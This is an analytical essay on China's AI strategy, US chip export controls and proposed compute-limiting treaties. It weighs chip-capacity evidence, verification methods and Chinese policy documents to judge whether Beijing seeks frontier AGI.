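# China's AI strategy and the US-led model of restricting computing power: what the evidence shows

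## Computing power, chip controls and the question at issue

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on a narrow class of computer chips, and the United States has put those chips at the centre of its AI policy towards China. Its export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods abroad, restrict which chips, chipmaking machines and memory reach Chinese firms. Most proposals for a US-Chinese agreement on AI would also limit how much computing power ("compute") either country may hold or use. Both approaches rely on many assumptions about what China wants, has and can do, and analysts disagree about much of this. Some think China is pursuing a different sort of AI altogether, while others see a rival that is short of chips.

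### What AI chips do and how to count them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by running data through it to adjust these parameters. Using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Both training and inference consist mainly of multiplying and adding many numbers at once, which ordinary processors do slowly. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began to train networks on graphics chips (GPUs), which perform many small calculations in parallel, and AI chips developed from that work. A current AI chip performs thousands of times as many operations per second as the controller chip in a car.

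Training AI models has taken ever more chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise over 13 years. Computing speed per dollar took two years or more to double, so much of the rise came from buying more chips. Running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, but serving a large public takes thousands, and by 2024 inference (running finished models) used most of the world's AI compute.

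Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, while a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in the whole training run. The standard approximation for training compute is six times the number of parameters used for each token (a fragment of a word), times the number of tokens in the training data. For example, the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained its model LongCat 2.0 on some 35 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, a design known as mixture-of-experts. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) uses these figures to estimate the model's training compute at about 10²⁵ FLOP (6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion). The formula leaves out communication and some parts of the network, so the estimate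 is accurate to an order of magnitude.

Dividing the number of operations in a computation by the speed of the chips gives the time it takes. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Ten thousand of them running at that speed without pausing would perform 10²⁵ such operations in about six days.

The H100 is also the common unit for adding up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has roughly half the H100's rated speed, by Epoch AI's figures, so two make about one H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e and has 170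 megawatts of power for its machines.

Epoch AI itself calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' rated specifications. A chip reaches its rated speed only when data arrives fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, and much of the time it doesn't. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that a tuned training run on about 6,000 Ascend chips achieved 30.0 percent of their rated speed. At that rate, the six days above become nineteen, not counting time lost to failures and restarts.

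Chips spend some of their time waiting for memory. To answer a question, a chip must fetch billions of stored parameters and do only a little arithmetic on each, so memory speed limits how fast it can answer. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives memory speeds of 3.2 terabytes a second for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 8 for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In training, thousands of chips must also exchange results at every step, over links slower than the memory on each chip. Eight Blackwell chips have a combined link speed of 14.4 terabytes a second and a combined memory speed of 64. A job on weaker chips needs more of them and spends more time on these exchanges. Software matters too. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to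 Nvidia.

Nvidia's chips also lose speed to waiting, but Cunningham's estimates suggest that they lose a different share of it than Huawei's, so the loss does not cancel out in a comparison. The estimates put Nvidia's GB300 at about five times Huawei's Ascend 950DT in raw computation, around three times in delivered inference, and eight to ten times in delivered training. On those figures, a count in H100e overstates Huawei's chips by up to a factor of two for training and understates them for inference. However, the ratios come from a model of the hardware, and judgements of a single chip can differ by more than a factor of two. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), DeepSeek's researchers rated Huawei's 910C at 60 percent of an H100. ChinaTalk places the same chip slightly below Nvidia's H20 for training, and the H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of the H200,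 a close relative of the H100. The two ratings are probably for different workloads.

ChinaTalk compares two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100e, one with 1.55 million mostly strong chips and the other with 7 million mostly weak ones, and concludes that only the first could train the next frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their day). LongCat suggests that this conclusion is a little too strong. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, each with less memory than an older Nvidia H800. This is evidence that many weak chips can finish a large training run, though with more time and engineering work. LongCat performs below the leading models, however, so it doesn't show whether weak chips can train a frontier model.

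### Who makes the chips and who uses them

Making an AI chip involves several companies, and only a few in the world can do most of the steps. Nvidia designs the leading chips and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Huawei designs the Ascend line, which increasingly depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. A finished AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data. The Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix make HBM. China's CXMT is only beginning to make it in quantity, and Epoch AI considers it the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Export restrictions keep these machines out of China, so SMIC prints the same layer in several passes on older ones, which is slower and costs more. The finished chips run in data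 centres, which need power, cooling and networks. A developer can own a data centre or rent time in one, which may be in another country (remote access).

More companies train AI models in China than in the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Three of the best-known Chinese companies are start-ups. According to CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise*, DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund in 2023, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia chips before US controls took effect. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was founded by Yang Zhilin, who studied under Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie.

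The larger companies can fund their AI work from other businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models and sells cloud computing. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, with more than 300 million monthly users according to Swissinfo's *Os principais atores da IA na China*. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has a reputation for caution in AI but is now spending more. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, owns data centres and trains its own Pangu models, so it both supplies other AI developers and competes with them. Many Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

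### Denying chips and agreeing limits

Sastry and colleagues explain why compute looks easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power, so outsiders can find them. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is very easy to copy. Chips can also be counted, and few firms supply them.

In one form of the compute-restriction model, the United States uses these properties to keep chips from China, which does not require China's consent. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the controls concern AI more than semiconductors. Together with investment at home, they are meant to widen the compute gap and help the United States be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In December 2025 John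 Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, went further and proposed holding China's total AI compute to 10 percent of American capacity, according to ChinaTalk.

The other form is an agreement in which both countries accept a limit and each can check that the other keeps it. Sastry and colleagues describe measures that such an agreement might use: an international registry of AI chips, reports of large training runs from the firms that rent out compute, monitoring that identifies the kind of job a cluster is running without exposing its contents, and physical caps on how many chips can work together. They also discuss hardware that would prevent any party from starting a risky training run alone. Some of these ideas still need basic research.

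Denying China chips changes the conditions under which an agreement would have to work. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has reason to buy smuggled chips or Huawei's, and Sastry and colleagues list evasion and decoupling among the risks of governing through compute. Smuggled chips are a problem for any registry that starts from a declared stock. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips amounting to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China through 2025. Foreign governments cannot cut off the supply of chips made in China, and they are less able to monitor the factories. As China makes more of its own chips, the concentration of the supply chain becomes less useful to anyone outside China.

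Denying China chips also affects the terms each side could accept in an agreement. About 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, so a freeze at present levels would preserve an American lead that the controls helped create. An equal ceiling would constrain the United States first. Access to chips could become part of a bargain. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's hardware, so the threat of cutting off supply gives Washington some leverage to hold Beijing to its commitments, but that leverage shrinks as Huawei's chips improve.

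### What "divergence" could mean

Chinese developers work differently from American ones. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes an industry that uses computing power sparingly, gives away model weights to win users, and builds AI into cars, phones and robots, while American firms spend heavily on giant data centres. Observers have many names for the Chinese path, and *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) lists "frugal innovation", "self-reliance" and state-controlled diffusion. These names reflect three separate claims about why the Chinese and American paths differ.

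One view, published in Fortune (2026), is that China is industrialising the use of AI and has little interest in winning a race for the most capable model. If so, China would use extra chips mostly to spread the use of AI, and a limit on the largest training runs would do little to hinder its goals.

Chinese developers may instead share American laboratories' goal but pursue it by different means. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek aimed to push the technological frontier forward, and American laboratories describe their own aims similarly. A developer with that aim might still judge better algorithms and open release to be a faster way to achieve it. In that case, denying chips would slow China less than Washington hopes, and a limit based only on FLOP would not account for part of China's progress.

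BOFIT leans towards a simpler explanation, that Chinese firms are following the American strategy but are short of computing power. It attributes their focus on efficiency largely to export restrictions and tighter finance. Companies in that position would build enormous clusters as soon as they could, and a limit on computing power that seems harmless to them today would constrain them later.

A company that trains a lean model on few chips and publishes the weights may not want anything bigger, may think this is the better method, or may have no choice. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, and Fortune's description of the Chinese ecosystem as "leaner by necessity, more open by design" combines two of them. The natural test is to ease the chip shortage and see what companies do, and changes in US rules sometimes come close to that. Even then, companies can continue practices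 they adopted because of the shortage, since engineers keep what they have learned and open models attract valuable customers. The explanation could also differ between state planners, a platform company with shareholders and the offshoot of a hedge fund.

Secrecy makes this worse, though it is hard to say by how much. CSIS argues that China has reason to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses, that large clusters could go unnoticed among aluminium smelters, and that modest official targets may be meant to mislead. This argument infers concealment from incentives, and almost any observation can fit it. Chinese companies also publish much that they would withhold under a strategy of concealment. For example, Huawei has presented its chip plans years ahead, and Meituan disclosed the size of its cluster.

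Several kinds of public evidence bear on different parts of the problem. Official plans and leaders' speeches set out declared goals. Company accounts, military procurement notices and job advertisements give some idea of where money and effort go. Epoch AI read more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese developers and found that they still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic chips. Analysts count chips using customs records, sales figures and satellite images, and forecast production from information about factories and memory supply. Researchers can also compare behaviour before and after changes in US rules. Tests of Chinese models show what developers have achieved with the compute they had, at least in the models they chose to release. Domestic regulation indicates how far Beijing can direct its own companies, and the record of talks shows what it has offered and refused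 when discussing limits on AI itself.

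## What proposals to limit computing power assume about China

Every proposal to restrict computing power depends on assumptions about China, some of which are often unstated. A close reading shows what would have to be true for each proposal to work, but determining whether it is true requires other evidence.

### The case for denial

Feith (2026) makes the fullest recent argument for keeping chips from China in *AI and the American Dream*, written testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. Feith says talent, capital, energy, data and compute will decide the competition, and grants that China is strong in many of them. Feith considers compute likely to be decisive because a developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire goes further and attributes the American lead to compute alone, judging that China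 equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity.

The proposals also assume that Chinese factories cannot make the best chips without the best chipmaking machines. McGuire expects the gap in processing power between Nvidia's best chip and Huawei's to grow from about five times in late 2025 to seventeen times in late 2027. Frontier training runs also keep growing, so a country can make more chips every year and still fall behind.

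CSIS, by contrast, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the leading American ones. CSIS thinks China can do this for now, with clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Restricting China's access to chips would prevent this later, once a single frontier model takes millions of chips, which CSIS expects by 2030 if current trends continue. If that is right, export controls would have little effect on the outcome of a race that ended in the next year or two.

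Critics reply that controls push China to build its own chips sooner. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so Beijing would pursue self-reliance in any case and looser rules would only subsidise it. This is a good argument about Beijing's motives, but it is weaker on how quickly China will build its own chips, because the controls also bring customers to Huawei.

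McGuire's premise about algorithms also poses a problem. If Chinese researchers are as good as American ones at finding ways to save compute, they can make up part of the shortage. The American lead then lasts only if American developers adopt the same methods and run them on more chips.

Feith acknowledges that Chinese companies rent American chips abroad, that smugglers bring others into China, and that Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China chipmaking equipment. A gap in US rules also appears to have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips for months, until the Commerce Department issued guidance on 31 May 2026. Feith wants Congress to extend the controls to rented compute and to require chip companies to build in ways of detecting diversion. The control over supply that advocates of denial want is therefore only partly in place.

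### A treaty to halt the frontier

The most detailed proposal for a negotiated agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a full treaty text by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could plausibly cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades, under the joint leadership of the United States and China.

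The treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first give its code and data to a technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. These limits are low. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the estimate for Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is ten times the 10²⁴ limit.

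To enforce the thresholds, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, place it in a declared facility and register its chips. The cutoff is 16 because that many H100s, at half their rated speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is enough to reach the 10²² FLOP threshold in a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would then use cameras and power meters to check what the declared chips were doing, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

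Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory onwards, including at the factories that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A plant that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because so few companies make the parts, and they mention China's own emerging supply chain only as a caveat. In practice, the rule would put foreign inspectors in the plants of the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and CXMT.

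The treaty would also restrict research, because a cap on FLOP becomes less effective as training methods improve. The proposal cites a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. The treaty would prohibit or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Checks would include interviewing researchers and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. The proposal estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of.

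An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. Each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Any country could ask for an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, but the council would have to agree unanimously. As written, this would let either China or the United States block an inspection on its own territory. The authors expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services.

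Enforcement starts with a complaint, which the accused country must answer within five days. The council can then order more monitoring, demand that a country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party may act alone to stop the development of superintelligence, through cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes, and the others promise not to retaliate. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The proposal's precedents for such action include strikes on Iran and Iraq, but both are far weaker than China or the United States, and a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres would be much harder to believe.

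### A deal in which China does the checking

China's shortage of chips could also make the United States the main country being monitored. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hypothetical future in which the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. Beijing fears that the system will rapidly improve itself, and threatens war. The two governments then agree to let China verify that American AI development is moving slowly. The monitoring is mostly one-directional because China has little compute to monitor. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

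The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast. It shows that "mutual" verification need not be symmetrical. But the arrangement works only if China's stock of chips is small and Washington knows it, since a hidden Chinese cluster could keep training while American ones slowed down.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that an agreement may be unnecessary if export controls and strong security preserve the American lead. The United States could then govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. In this respect, denying China chips is an alternative to negotiating with it, although controls that concentrate chips in a few countries would also make an agreement easier to monitor.

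### What inspectors could and could not do today

The methods a treaty needs most are the least ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms by how close they are to use. Governments can already inspect sites, meter electricity, restrict exports and require cloud companies to report. Software can identify AI training from a cluster's power and network use with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators who disguise their work. Secure FLOP counters inside chips, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and remote off-switches all need more research. Ansari cites an estimate that the counters will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will take four more years before enough chips have them.

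Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors can make up for much of the missing verification technology if they can enter data centres. An early agreement would therefore have to be more intrusive than a later one, with foreign officials in Chinese and American data centres from the start.

Even on-site inspectors can be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to pass an inspection after the real servers had gone. They recommend several overlapping checks and think methods developed for export controls could later be used for an international agreement.

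One such method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signed message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and possible within about a year, though it provides little information about chips still in a warehouse. Washington could make it a condition of exporting Nvidia's chips, but only Beijing could impose it on Huawei's Ascend chips.

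Finding undeclared clusters is harder than monitoring declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and conclude that enforcement would fail here first. Satellites can generally spot a site of 10,000 H100e, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that level and missed all four below it. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

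How much this matters depends on the threshold. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e running at half its rated speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day. Two of the eight proposals set their ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same cluster would take about three years to reach. A higher cap is far easier to verify, but it permits much more capable models.

### Six assumptions

Six assumptions about AI and China underlie these proposals, and no proposal needs all of them equally.

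| Assumption | Denial of chips | 2025 draft treaty | Monitoring mainly in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Frontier AI needs many specialised chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The chips can be found and counted | Partly, to stop smuggling | Yes, in both countries | Yes, including China's small stock |
| 3. The United States and its allies control the supply | Yes | Helpful | Yes, to keep China's stock small |
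| 4. China seeks the same frontier | Yes | Partly | No |
| 5. Beijing can make its developers comply | No | Yes | Partly |
| 6. Beijing would accept a limit that may leave it behind | No | Yes | Hardly |

If assumption 1 is false, everything else in the table fails too. Evidence against it would include a Chinese model that matched the best American system of the same month with a small fraction of the compute, or a frontier model trained on consumer hardware. A Chinese model that matches last year's American one with less compute is not evidence against it, because methods improve everywhere. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes such cases hard to judge because some of the computing was done on someone else's chips.

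Discovering a large Chinese cluster that had run for years without foreign analysts noticing would undermine assumption 2. Estimates that stay far apart also weaken it, and the top of the range for smuggled chips is already more than five times the bottom. A policy of denying China computing power can still work despite errors of this kind, as long as the overall gap stays wide. The draft treaty allows much less error, because enforcing it requires finding clusters worth about half a million dollars.

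Large-scale Chinese production of chips and memory could disprove assumption 3, especially if a developer then trained a leading model on that hardware. Smuggling and remote access weaken the assumption less, because better enforcement might stop them. The treaty could in principle work without allied control of supply, provided Beijing let inspectors into its factories.

Assumption 4 is the hardest to test. Chinese companies that had plenty of chips and still kept their training runs small would count against it. A refusal to buy American chips is weaker evidence, since McGuire reads Beijing's rejection of Nvidia's H20 as almost certainly a bargaining tactic. Denial depends heavily on this assumption, since a lead at the frontier needs no protection from a country that isn't trying to reach it. The treaty depends on it less, but still includes China on the expectation that Chinese developers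 would carry on if the United States stopped alone. The proposal estimates that the nearest one would catch up in about six months.

Assumption 5 is that Beijing can restrain dozens of companies, as well as universities and local governments, as the treaty requires. Evidence that developers ignored official instructions about chips, or that local officials sheltered undeclared data centres, would count against it. Success in censoring chatbots would support it only weakly, because anyone can check a chatbot's answers but very few people can see a training run.

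Assumption 6 concerns what China would give up. The treaty sets the same training caps for both countries, but the United States would keep most of the chips for running permitted models, and the restrictions on chip research could hold Chinese factories behind TSMC's. China would need the council's consent, and therefore Washington's, even to move advanced chipmaking equipment within its own borders. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would also give up its technological lead. They accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign, but expect that to change once leaders understand the danger. The assumption would look weak if Beijing refused to discuss limits while the chip controls lasted, or demanded a guaranteed supply of chips in return. Monitoring mainly in the United States would avoid most of this difficulty because Washington would make the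 larger sacrifice, but in the scenario it takes a Chinese threat of war to bring that about.

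## What Chinese plans and leaders' speeches say

Assumption 4, that China seeks the same frontier as the United States, is partly a claim about what Beijing wants, and Beijing publishes a great deal about that. *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, by the policy analyst Matt Sheehan, describes China's technology plans as the first half of a call and response, unlike American laws, which specify who must do what and with how much money. The leadership names a technology as a priority and lists hundreds of things that might advance it. Local officials then start projects that could earn them promotion, and companies rush to get the subsidies. After the national AI plan of 2017, one district police force in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into a venture fund for AI.

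### From the 2017 plan to the 2025 Politburo session

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Its stated goal was to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, which Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links to Beijing's current efforts to shape global AI rules. One of the plan's research topics has been important in later arguments: "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. According to ChinaTalk, however, the main official priorities in those years were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation, and a much-advertised AI "megaproject" spread about $300 million over dozens of small research projects.

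In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. He urged scientists to enter the field's "uncharted zones" and wanted China to control the key technologies itself. The session came four years before the main American chip controls, which supports Feith's argument that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance with or without them.

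The Politburo first used the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Xi's next major intervention came in April 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention, when he told colleagues at another Politburo study session to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势) in AI. He wanted advances in basic theory, methods and tools, as well as AI hardware and software that China could control and that worked together. He also wanted companies to lead a research system closely tied to industry. Jamestown takes the passages it quotes as a tacit endorsement of AGI, although they do not mention it.

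Outsiders see only summaries of these sessions. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the April 2025 briefing. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Zheng does not consider data processing enough for AGI, and that he expects an AGI to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust as they change. The leaders have at least heard from a scientist who takes AGI seriously, but outsiders cannot tell from his invitation whether they agreed with him.

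### Adoption targets in "AI Plus"

In August 2025 the State Council issued a directive on spreading AI through the economy, known as the "AI Plus" opinions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated its opening under the title *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). Under the directive, AI should be part of six broad fields by 2027, including science, industry, public services and government. The "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) should exceed 70 percent by then and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have become an "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

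It is unclear what these percentages measure. The newsletter Geopolitechs interprets the first as 70 percent of people using AI in daily life, while Sheehan thinks officials wrote the targets too vaguely for anyone to measure precisely. The ministries' published figures don't resolve this. According to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, the industry ministry has announced that over 30 percent of large industrial companies use AI, but this is different from what the targets measure.

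Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* links the motive for the policy to China's ageing population. People over 60 make up about 22 percent of the population now and will make up 32.5 percent by 2035. With fewer workers, growth has to come from higher total factor productivity, the part of output that increases in labour and capital don't explain. AI can raise productivity only if ordinary firms, farms and hospitals use it.

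The directive also covers the supply of AI. The State Council promises support for AI chips and the software that runs on them, a national network linking data centres, and affordable computing for ordinary users. It also calls for faster work on "ultra-large intelligent-computing clusters" (Geopolitechs' translation) and research into training and running models more efficiently. Trivium interprets the efficiency research as a way around the American chip controls. Neither Trivium nor Sheehan found any mention of AGI in the directive.

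### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, has more authority than a directive on a single technology. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) notes that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one focuses mostly on using it. Many of the new plan's phrases come almost word for word from AI Plus.

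Self-reliance has become more urgent. Paul Triolo points out in the forum that the previous plan predates the 2022 chip controls, and that the new one puts far more emphasis on removing bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. Planners promise exceptional measures to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, and they list high-performance AI chips first among AI research tasks. They also want more efficient ways to train and run models. The 2025 draft treaty would prohibit or control both kinds of work.

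The plan also includes measures to get more out of the chips China already has, which Kendra Schaefer of Trivium attributes to the export controls. A national network would send work to underused data centres, and central planners would restrain local governments that had built data centres without enough demand or power. The state would also encourage organisations to move from their own servers to large public clouds. Only about 28 percent of Chinese computing is in the cloud, against roughly 60 percent in the United States, so many small installations compete for the same scarce chips. Schaefer argues that this approach makes sense because Beijing can do little more to speed up chip engineering but can directly reduce waste.

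The plan briefly mentions AGI. In a passage on agents, robotics and other technologies, the planners encourage researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation Qian uses. A separate list of brain research projects includes a general intelligence system modelled on the brain. Neither passage gives a date, budget or target. Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that AGI is missing from the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, and infers that officials regard AGI as a longer-term goal.

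Official wording on very largeclusters has changed several times. AI Plus was meant to speed up their deployment, but the Five-Year Plan provides only for studies of whether to build them. Three months later, on 29 June 2026, a State Council meeting decided to accelerate their construction and to support companies in basic research and "frontier exploration", according to Wei's report for the state news agency Xinhua (2026, *国务院常务会议解读｜国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作*). None of these texts specifies the clusters' size, and the clusters could serve users of existing models as well as train new ones. Still, the repeated attention to them suggests that planners see some need for concentrated computing power.

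### "Super intelligence" in autumn 2026

No central Chinese document from autumn 2026 appears to make superintelligence a goal, though some English-language coverage could give that impression. In September President Trump told the United Nations that the American government would start calling AI "super intelligence". The White House then said that Xi had agreed to use the term too. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美國將「人工智能」改稱「超級智能」，中國外交部：尊重有關提法* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts. The Chinese account used the ordinary word for artificial intelligence, 人工智能, and the foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

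On 9 October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued joint opinions on "new quality productive forces", Xi's phrase for growth through technology. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* describes them as guidelines on "super intelligence", but VOA uses the new American term for AI in general. The Paper's account of the Chinese text, *中共中央、国务院：加快人工智能等数智技术创新* (2026), uses 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). The National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026) summarises the AI provisions. Its summary covers AI Plus, breakthroughs in basic theory, the supply of computing power, and systems for risk warning and emergency response, but does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

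Two more directives followed in October. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中辦、國辦：全面實施「人工智能+」行動* (2026) summarises one, which repeats the commitment to AI Plus and puts companies in charge of state research projects with industrial aims. The other is about jobs. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國務院：加快開發AI領域新職業* (2026), the government wants AI to go first to dangerous and hard-to-fill jobs, and wants to limit its pace in labour-intensive industries. Beijing is therefore prepared to slow even the spread of AI where it threatens employment.

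### Does Beijing seek AGI?

Trivium and Sheehan both conclude from AI Plus that Beijing's priority is to spread AI through the economy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that there was no sign of a crash programme to build it. Jamestown argued in October 2025 that this is a misreading, and that Beijing pursues frontier research and wide adoption together and has gradually written AGI into policy since 2017. Both sides accept that adoption matters and that the state supports some AGI research, but they disagree about whether AGI is one research topic among many or a goal that organises the rest.

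Much of the argument concerns the term 通用人工智能. The first two characters can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase may refer to AI with human-like breadth or to a system that does more than one job. ChinaTalk, which presented the dispute in early 2025 as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", has good evidence for the second, narrower meaning. A couple of months after the Politburo used the term in 2023, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily cited that meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. State media often use such articles to explain new policy language.

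The Five-Year Plan makes it harder to read 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" rather than "artificial general intelligence". Qian points out that the planners mention it separately from "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), as if the two were different things. Costigan still prefers "general-purpose AI", and commenters on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* argue over the same choice. Qian's reading fits this passage better, because the plan talks of exploring pathways to 通用人工智能, and general-purpose models already exist. But that reading is still far from superintelligence, or even from the American idea of a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work.

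Jamestown's case for continuity relies heavily on calls for original breakthroughs. It interprets Xi's 2018 speech as presupposing AGI ambitions, although Xi did not use the term. Because the AI Plus directive promotes agents and large models, Jamestown says it "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark. By that standard, almost any ambitious research policy would count as an AGI policy, so the argument would be hard to disprove.

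The local programmes are stronger evidence because they show officials attaching the term "general AI" to institutions and budgets. The Beijing city government and two ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore new routes to AGI through robotics and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province had a three-year plan for "general AI", and in April 2025 Shanghai divided the field into subfields such as embodied and scientific intelligence.

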